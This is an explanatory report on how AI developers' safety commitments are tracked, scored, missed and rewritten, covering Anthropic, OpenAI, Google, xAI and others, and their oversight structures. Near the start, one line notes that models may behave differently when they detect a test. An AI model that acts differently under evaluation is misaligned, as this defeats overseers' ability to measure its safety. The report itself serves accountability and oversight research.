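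Some warnings happen only once, so they can't be tracked as a rate. Before an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, part of the plant became unusually cold. Esso had an excellent injury record at the time and didn't treat the incident as a warning. A tracking team needs a way to raise a single strange event with senior managers, even if it doesn't fit any of the team's categories.

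### When the test or the threshold changes

Comparing a developer's safety over time requires a stable measure, and few exist for AI. A test stops being useful when models get nearly everything right, because a much more capable model can't score much higher. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

Definitions change too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, included a threshold for automated research. A model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The difference is important because researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily make twice as much progress, since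 they may, for example, have to wait for the same computers.

In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again to deal with another ambiguity. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. Without AI's help they would now improve by only 5, perhaps because computing power has become harder to add, but automated research brings the rate back to 10. AI has doubled what the rate would have been, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because progress might well continue at the same pace. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and it conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

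Both clarifications are reasonable, but each time Anthropic chose the meaning that is harder for a model to satisfy. However, the July version also adds a second way to cross the threshold that wasn't in the February version: a model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, even if progress hasn't accelerated.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report covering the model if the public version omits important information. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it has promised to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The company therefore has an interest in where the threshold lies, even if it revised the wording for good reasons.

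It can be hard to tell whether a revision made a threshold stricter. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the February version, a model could cross the threshold by significantly helping a team make such weapons. Now it has to be able to replace the scarce experts the team would otherwise need, which seems harder to satisfy. But the February version also required that the weapons be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and now comparable damage is enough, which is easier to satisfy.

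A tracking team can't stop a company from changing a definition, and shouldn't want to if the old one was confused. But it can keep the old wording and judge the next few models by both versions. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the team should tell the directors. It should also record what the company knew about its models when it changed the wording, because a revision made just after a worrying test result is more suspect than one made months before. Outsiders can compare the published wordings but can't check the timing of a change against unpublished test results.

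A developer can run an old evaluation alongside its replacement on a few models to learn how the scores relate. When an evaluation becomes too easy, the tracking team should record that it no longer gives useful information, not that the safeguards have improved.

### What a tracker can certify

A tracking team can certify that somebody took a step, such as running an evaluation before a release, or that a control worked on a sample. Suppose the team draws 300 requests for access to model weights at random from a quarter's records and finds that all had the required approval. By the formula for rare events, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the quarter's recorded requests lacked approval. The calculation is much more reliable here than for releases, because the team chose the requests at random from a single list. But it covers only that quarter's recorded requests, so it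 would miss a thief who bypassed the system.

The same calculation fails for a safeguard against jailbreaks. If 300 test attacks all fail, it doesn't follow that fewer than 1% of real attacks will succeed, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. They keep trying until something works, and then they can share it. The team can certify that the safeguard withstood these 300 attacks, and should say who made the attacks and how much time they had.

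Independent tracking of safety commitments can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Somebody has to estimate how much harm is still possible, compare it with the benefits of releasing the model, and decide whether it is fair to impose that risk on people outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review, which it says covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

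That is a sensible limit for a reviewer who can't measure the outcomes, but readers may take a good result as evidence that the models are safe. The tracking team can reduce this risk by wording its conclusions narrowly. It can defend a statement such as "All 300 requests we sampled had approval." A broader judgement, such as "the model weights are secure", should carry the name of the executive who made it.

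## The public record of AI safety commitments kept, missed and rewritten

Outsiders can't draw a random sample of an AI developer's access requests, so they mostly have to judge whether it keeps its promises from what it chooses to publish. Researchers and campaign groups have used those publications to score many companies. The scores help readers compare companies but rarely explain why a company missed a particular promise. There is better evidence of the reasons for a few lapses, which the companies, departing employees or journalists have described in some detail.

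### From public documents to a score

The most detailed scorecard is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 companies that made these commitments from 2023 onward, using only what each had published by the end of 2024. The commitments were too vague to score as written. For example, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams without saying what that would involve.

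Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and wrote a test for each. For example, a company got the point for empowering its trust and safety team if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Each company's score was the share of the 30 tests it passed.

Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions, 30 for each company. They gave the same answer to 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. An agreement rate of 76% is therefore about halfway between guesswork and full agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

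The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The gap doesn't show that signing led any company to do more, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal practices were already closer to the commitments.

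Every question counts equally, so the score has the same weakness as a count of completed milestones. Seven of the 30 questions are about public reporting and only three are about protecting model weights. A company could publish excellent documentation, leave its weights unprotected and still score 90%. Some points were also easy to get. All 16 companies passed a question about joining an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium set up by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the question about actually sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that let it test their models.

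The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits the details they report. Of the other five companies, three passed two of the three questions and two passed at most one each, for a total of at most 8 passes out of 48, or 17%.

### What a company's silence means

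A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence. The company may have broken its promise or kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

The less often companies publish evidence of the safety work they do, the weaker silence is as evidence that a company hasn't done it. Suppose 50 out of 100 companies protect their weights properly, and 30 of those 50 are the only ones that publish anything about it. Of the 70 silent companies, 20 (29%) are protecting their weights. If only 10 publish anything, 40 of the 90 silent companies (44%) are protecting theirs. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth.

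Wang and colleagues argue that most companies could say more without weakening their security. For each of the three questions about weights, at least one company passed. Only Anthropic, for instance, indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and a thief learns very little from knowing that it exists. The researchers want future commitments to specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and to require a progress report, perhaps after six months.

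The other main scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, but the institute left out the protection of model weights because companies disclose so little about it. A company that says nothing about its weights therefore loses points on only one of the two scorecards. A tracking team inside the company wouldn't have to either penalize silence or skip the subject, because it could look at the list of people with access to the weights.

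### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public sources and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts then gave each company a letter grade in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall results, the grades in the two areas most relevant to tracking, and whether each company had published the safety framework that signatories promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

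| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Framework promised in Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | Published |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | Published |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | Did not sign |
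| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | Published |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not published |

These grades depend much more on judgement than the White House scores do. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator, so they could treat a serious failing as more important than several minor ones. But readers can't work out how the experts reached a grade, especially as the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also admits that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

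Some grade changes since the previous edition may have little to do with how the companies behaved. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, and xAI from a D to an F. Between editions, the institute added indicators on military work and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and a new expert joined the panel. OpenAI was only 0.02 short of a C+. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, so the experts had less information about it.

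The institute is not a neutral party. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The complaint is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still hasn't published the framework it promised.

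### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and the British government's page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. The companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). This promise should have been easy to check because it had a deadline and required published documents.

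Outsiders still reached different answers. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies with published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had announced in February that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta, Mistral and xAI, although Meta had published a framework. METR's list showed whether a document existed, while The Midas Project judged whether the company had done everything it promised. A tracking team has to choose between the same two standards when it decides whether to close a commitment.

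Mistral and Z.ai had not published a framework by June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as published and "substantially implemented", but the claim about implementation comes from Anthropic's own answer to the survey.

The companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy systems if they couldn't sufficiently mitigate the risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The institute's entry on the Seoul commitments covers only whether each company has published and implemented a framework. A company could therefore remove this promise from its framework without any change to the entry.

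### Four promises that companies missed or disputed

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over the next four years. The amount was fixed, so it would not grow if OpenAI secured more later. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, it had promised 20 units by July 2027, or an average of 5 a year. If OpenAI's total use then grew to 500 units a year, those 5 units would be 1% of it, while someone who remembered only the 20% figure would expect 100 units.

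In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never come close to getting the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do. Later that summer, OpenAI told US senators that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company, not for a single team.

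That explanation makes the promise easier to keep. OpenAI made the pledge for work on controlling superintelligent AI, but "safety" can also include filtering harmful answers from products it already sells, which it would have to pay for anyway. OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise, but outsiders can't judge whether it is on track unless it publishes figures and says what it counts as safety work.

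Whether Google kept one of its promises to the White House depends on what counts as a release. It had promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering their abilities, limitations and safety tests. On March 25, 2025, it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report. It published a short one on April 16.

Google said that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model before releasing it, and that it publishes reports when a model becomes generally available. That August, about 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. The White House commitments set no deadline for the reports, so there is no way to measure how many days late Google was. But a safety report is meant to inform people about a model they can use, and people could already use this one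 in March.

xAI's lapse is the simplest. It met the Seoul deadline in February 2025 only with a draft, which covered future models, and the company promised a revised version within three months. That made it due in May. xAI let the date pass without a public explanation and published its framework in August. Even then, publishing the document didn't settle whether it would affect what the company did. The institute's 2026 index found no procedure connecting the framework's danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

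Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 were a much smaller lapse, missing a three-month deadline by only three days. This is also the only one of the four lapses that the company disclosed itself. Any public list of lapses therefore partly reflects which companies keep good records and publish them, and a developer that never checked its own dates wouldn't appear on it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

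If a company rewrites a promise before it falls due, a record of missed deadlines won't include the change. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer includes that commitment.

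Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but, according to GovAI, weakened its promise to build stronger ones in future. For example, the old policy required more capable models to have security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their weights, while the new one only recommends this for the industry as a whole. In return, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks from its models and introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

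The old promise had exceptions that many readers missed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if another developer had reached the same danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards instead of strong ones, and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

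The rewrite also removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. Under the old policy, once a model reached that threshold, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 has a single, higher threshold based on how much AI speeds up progress, and only recommends that the industry make such a case. The change came in the same month as Anthropic's difficult judgement about Claude Opus 4.6, but work on the new policy had begun a year earlier, so the timing doesn't show that the difficulty caused the change.

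### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He argues that the promise to pause put great pressure on the company to conclude that its models fell short of the higher thresholds. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, the policy would require safeguards that the company had no realistic way of building in time, so it would have to pause. He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure.

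He also thinks the policy distorted safety work. In his view, protecting model weights from the most capable states would require Anthropic to stop developing models, possibly for years, or restrict their use so much that the effect would be similar. Staff preparing for that standard could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon. Even the lower standard Anthropic did reach concentrated effort on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that more routine security work suffered as a result.

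Karnofsky isn't against public commitments in general. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons. That took cooperation between many departments with different priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without a goal that everyone knew the leadership supported. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The policy's later requirements came from asking what would make the risks low, without asking whether anyone could meet them.

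Karnofsky also argues that a company that pauses alone may achieve little. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a lot of research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work at such a point would struggle to convince anyone else of the danger, and some competitors would gladly overtake it. Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could still be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to commit to it.

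### The case against it

The critics mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a dangerous model. Before the change, releasing one without the promised safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation and might have led regulators to step in. GovAI's researchers doubt that a report defending the release while calling its risk unacceptable would get the same reaction. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to governments because Anthropic stood to lose so much from it.

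They also point out that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and that some of those people now trust its other promises less. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. GovAI's researchers think Anthropic could have kept more commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. These would have been a fairly small burden, and a tracking team could check them easily.

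The AI Safety Index is harsher. One of its experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Anthropic can't have caused all of this, because in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI had already given itself room to relax its requirements in response to competitors. But Anthropic's change makes it easier for other companies to do the same, and GovAI's researchers fear that they will copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports and the roadmap.

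By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the institute, this would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it. They reason that Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and either fallen behind its competitors or used the exception, which would have rewarded the company for playing down the extra risk. They think dropping the promise openly was better than either. This is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, but if there was a real chance that it would, the public lost a safeguard that risk reports don't replace.

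Karnofsky's point about distorted assessments has another possible remedy. The people judging a model were under pressure because an unwelcome finding would have had such serious consequences for their employer. Anthropic made those consequences less serious, but it could instead have given the judgement to people with less to lose from it, much as the experiment in Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the factories. Independent assessors wouldn't have resolved Karnofsky's other complaint, that a security standard was unachievable.

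### What an internal tracker could have caught

A tracking team would have had the best chance of preventing Anthropic's late evaluations and xAI's late framework. Both companies had committed to finish a specific piece of work by a clear date, so a team could have checked whether it was done. A warning a few weeks ahead would probably have been enough for Anthropic. xAI was months late, so a reminder would have helped only if one of its leaders wanted to meet the date.

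At Google, a tracker would have been most useful before the launch, because preparing to monitor the promise would have meant asking which version of a model counts as released. Google might well have given the same answer it gave later, but it would not yet have had a missing report to defend, and its directors could have objected.

The shortage of computing power at OpenAI would have been easy to see from inside, because companies record who uses their chips. By May 2024, 10 of the 48 months had passed, so at a steady pace the work should have received about a fifth of the promised total. A slow start might have been sensible while the team was still hiring, and OpenAI could have allowed for that by writing down in 2023 how much it expected the work to use each year, as British departments did for the Delivery Unit. If Fortune's account is right, the leaders already knew about the shortage,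 because they were refusing the requests for computing power. But the board, the only other group that could have supplied the chips, could have learned about it from a tracker months before Leike told the public.

Mistral and Z.ai probably didn't forget a public promise for 16 months. Their leaders seem to have had other priorities, and a tracker could at most have made them say so.

Anthropic rewrote its commitment deliberately and explained the change at length. But Karnofsky, a senior adviser on the policy, had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the announcement. Throughout that year, people outside the company could read a promise that he thought was a mistake. Companies need to discuss such doubts privately, so a tracker shouldn't publish every one. But a tracker could have told the directors that the promise was in question and asked them to consider this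 whenever the company relied on the promise in public.

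## What AI developers' documents say about who checks

Anthropic's directors could not count on hearing that the promise to pause was in doubt unless somebody had the job of telling them. The leading developers' published rules give some idea of who has such jobs. For each company, it helps to know who records the commitments, who judges whether the company has met them, whom that person reports to, and who can overrule the judgement.

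Published rules show how a company designed its checks, but its staff may do better or worse in practice. A company may also have an audit team it has never mentioned. But it has less reason to keep quiet about such a team than about how it protects its model weights, because announcing the team would earn it some credit and would not help thieves. Silence about an audit team is therefore stronger evidence that none exists than silence about security is that the weights are unprotected.

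### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, one executive holds most of these jobs. The Responsible Scaling Officer implements the Responsible Scaling Policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, and proposes changes to the policy. As Anthropic describes the role, the officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, receives reports of possible noncompliance, and interprets the policy where its wording is unclear.

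In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone that senior can easily get documents and meetings that an ordinary auditor might struggle to get. But under the IIA's standards he couldn't give assurance on the policy, because he runs it. The policy also doesn't specify who the officer reports to or who can dismiss them.

A good argument for combining these jobs is that safety work often needs several departments to cooperate, and an officer who controls resources can settle a dispute between them, whereas a tracker could only report it. But if the officer gives a project too few engineers and it falls behind, the same officer decides whether the delay breaks the policy.

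Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy illustrates the problem. Besides the late evaluations and the missing testing techniques, Anthropic reported that it had changed the tasks in one evaluation without updating the policy, and that its tests in one area weren't designed to show the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned. It addressed three of these four shortfalls by changing the policy. It lengthened the interval between evaluations, cleared up an ambiguity about the tasks, and dropped the fixed margin, which it couldn't reliably measure. It also began to track the gaps in its testing techniques.

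Each change may have been right, but three changed rules out of four is a high proportion, and a company needs somebody who will argue for keeping the rule and improving the work. The officer can't change the policy alone. The chief executive must join in proposing a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy doesn't require this for changes to the roadmap.

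### How a breach would reach the board

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its protections against them. The first under its new policy came out in February 2026 and is more than 100 pages long. The company promises either to keep its practices in line with each report or to track and disclose noteworthy deviations, so somebody there should already be tracking continuing commitments. An engineer might discover, for example, that a security control described in the latest report has been switched off for three weeks.

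The engineer can report the lapse anonymously. She doesn't have to go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, because Anthropic promises that at least one other recipient will be an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If her complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company has to investigate, document its findings and protect her from retaliation.

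The board then hears about her report in a quarterly update, whether or not the investigation supports it. This is probably the best of Anthropic's internal checks, since executives can't dismiss a complaint without the directors learning that it existed. The board hears sooner if the complaint is found to be true and to involve a material safety risk, but the company makes both judgements itself, and the policy doesn't name an investigator. If the investigation wrongly rejects the complaint, the directors could wait almost three months to learn of it, which is most of the time between two major releases.

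A lapse should appear in the next Risk Report even if no one complains about it. Anthropic's experts draft the report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the colleagues' criticisms.

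Passing on the criticisms is a good rule, because the directors can read the objections without an executive summarising them. But they normally read them after the decision. The exception is when Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its own models add little to it. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. This requirement is sensible, because executives might be especially tempted to excuse a danger in that situation, but it applies only if somebody admits that the argument plays a "major role".

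Ordinary Anthropic employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and any of them might notice an omission. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance, but it decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred is still many readers, but receiving the report doesn't give them the duty or the time to check it.

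### The trust and the outside reviewers

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is best placed to challenge Anthropic's executives from outside management. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of the board. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval to select the reviewers. This partly resembles the Gujarat experiment, in which plants could no longer choose their auditors, but Anthropic still proposes the reviewers.

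The trust's influence may worry investors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic, in its filing to go public, warned that its governance might make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers. This could protect directors who delay a profitable release, but it could also protect executives who ignore a safety problem. In the second case, shareholders would have to rely on the trust and the board to act.

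An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare the omissions serious enough, so no single executive can prevent a review by denying that they are. But Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. GovAI considers these conditions narrow, and points out that Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Zvi similarly complains that Anthropic promises to make good safety arguments in the reports but also decides what counts as a good argument.

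When a review takes place, the reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on companies like it for revenue, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise criticise both the report and the way Anthropic treated them.

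METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that outsiders with internal access can find things that readers of the company's public risk report can't. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving at about twice the rate of a year earlier. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

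Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was the Responsible Scaling Officer before Kaplan, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. Those are real risks, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. METR has less reason than Anthropic to play down the acceleration because it takes no payment for this work, though developers do give it free use of their models.

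McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If so, at least one senior person at the company held a view close to METR's, yet the public report still gave a weaker impression. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a later post by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises METR as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. Of its checks, this is the closest to commitment tracking, but the company hasn't promised to publish the result. Anthropic's log of policy changes and shortfalls, which ran to May 2026, contains no such review, though one may have taken place in private. A procedural review should be easier to publish than a Risk Report because it can confirm, without describing any model, that the company met a deadline or consulted the trust.

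The policy also requires a regular internal review, but doesn't specify who does it, how often, or who reads it. In its non-binding security plans of October 2024, Anthropic proposed an Executive Risk Council that would periodically check whether the company's security programme complied with contracts, regulations and internal policies. The council could do some of a tracking team's work, but executives would sponsor it, so it wouldn't be independent of them.

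### The roadmap as a tracking record

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a better public record than most companies keep. By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had logged 12 dated updates but had not named the person who decided that each goal was complete. The table lists the result Anthropic recorded for each goal it has closed.

| Goal | Due | Recorded result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed with two projects, announced April 2 | Whether both had started by April 1 |
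| Report on customer data retention | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29, with no follow-up goal | Whether Anthropic now detects more misuse |
| Inventory and cost analysis for extreme security | May 15, then September 30, 2026 | Completed September 30 | Whether the cost analysis exists |
| Prototype for tracing outputs to a set of model weights | September 30, 2026 | Completed September 30 | How well it would resist an attacker |
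| Policy proposals for managing AI risks | July 1, 2026 | Fulfilled, announced July 8 | Whether Anthropic published them by July 1 |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19 | Whether Anthropic considers any part missed |
| Jailbreak-finding method at least as good as the bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 | Whether it works as well for chemical weapons |

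Some of the uncertainty is only about dates. On July 8 Anthropic announced that it considered its Advanced AI Framework to fulfil the policy goal, but the log doesn't include the framework's publication date. The framework may have been on time or up to a week late. A tracking team would record the completion and announcement dates separately, as Anthropic did for the jailbreak goal.

The announcements can also come well after the deadline. Two goals were due on September 30 and another on October 1, but Anthropic reported the results of all three on October 19. The policy requires updates on whether the company achieves its goals but doesn't specify how soon. For almost three weeks, neither an outsider nor a director who relied on the public page could tell whether Anthropic had met the deadlines.

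The prototype for tracing outputs has the best evidence of use. Anthropic reports that it now signs all its internal "token traffic" (the pieces of text that its models read and produce) and that this has caught one extremely rare, harmless fault. This shows that the system is running and can detect something, but not that it would catch an attacker.

### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution, a public document, describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. In February 2026 the company set a goal to systematically check whether its training data and its models' behaviour matched the Constitution. It had moderate confidence in some parts of the goal and high confidence in others.

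In July, Anthropic reworded its promise to keep the public version of its Constitution up to date. It had promised to publish changes within 90 days of making them internally. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. If Anthropic changed the Constitution on January 1 and deployed such a model on May 1, its deadline would move from April 1 to July 30. The company called this a clarification. There is a case for the new rule, since a draft that never shapes a deployed model matters less to the public, but the rule allows a longer delay.

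Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, eighteen days after it was due. The company had kept the Constitution public and up to date, and had reported how well each model it assessed followed the document. It had also used interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, in its recent assessments. But it had promised to "thoroughly red-team" its alignment arguments, that is, try hard to find flaws in them, and it admitted to doing less of this than intended. When it set the goal, it had acknowledged that its earlier exercises weren't thorough enough. A tracking team would probably have recorded that part as missed and the rest as mostly met, neither of which is clear from the word "retired".

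Anthropic had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the Constitution. It did this and found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it stopped running the check routinely. A later check on another sample also found nothing.

That may have been a good reason to stop, but a weak check can find nothing even when the data have problems. Staff could test the check by secretly adding 20 examples that clearly conflict with the Constitution. If the check finds 18 of them, a clean result on the real data is reassuring, but if it finds only three, the clean result means little. Before accepting the decision to stop, a tracking team could have asked whether anybody had run such a test.

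Retiring this goal left the alignment part of the roadmap without a dated goal. Anthropic is reconsidering which goals work best for alignment and promises to publish more of its thinking, but gives no date for doing so. The policy still lists systematic alignment assessments among the company's plans for models that can automate research. Another part of the roadmap lists them among the things Anthropic expects to have done by the time such models arrive, which it thinks could be early 2027. It is therefore hard to tell which parts of the old goal are still promises.

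The documents have also been inconsistent in other details. After postponing Phase 1 to September 30, Anthropic gave the right date in its log but September 15 in its list of goals, and took about 12 weeks to correct the error. The roadmap still used the February definition of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities months after the company had revised it in the policy. These mistakes are minor and easy to make when several teams maintain several documents. A single register of commitments, with one person responsible for it, would prevent most of them.

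### Anthropic's open goals

Some of Anthropic's remaining goals would be easier to miss than others. By July 1, 2027, it aims to make a "strong majority" of the security improvements on a list. It added data-centre and platform security to that list in October 2026. If a list of 20 items grows to 26, 16 completed items fall from 80% of the list to about 62%. A tracking team should report progress on the original list separately from the additions.

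By January 15, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish either a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against making one. It would miss this goal only if it published neither. This is reasonable for an uncertain project, but an explanation shouldn't count as much as a proposal in a tally of goals achieved.

Anthropic calls the goal most relevant to tracking "eyes on everything". By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Such records could also show when engineers ran an evaluation or switched off a safeguard. A tracking team with access to them wouldn't have to rely on reports from the people responsible for the work.

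Anthropic's practice is sometimes stricter than its published commitments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on November 30, 2026, that the company had raised the safety standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of training from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

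But in January someone will have to decide whether Anthropic has met the new standards. By then, the company will have expensive computers idle and competitors to worry about, so the people responsible for the work will be under pressure to approve it. A tracking team would want the standards in writing before then, along with the name of the person who will make that decision.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board

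Other developers describe their arrangements in less detail, and all of them revise their rules, so this section gives the date of each version it describes. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI separated advice from decisions more clearly than Anthropic does. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, oversees compliance with the framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

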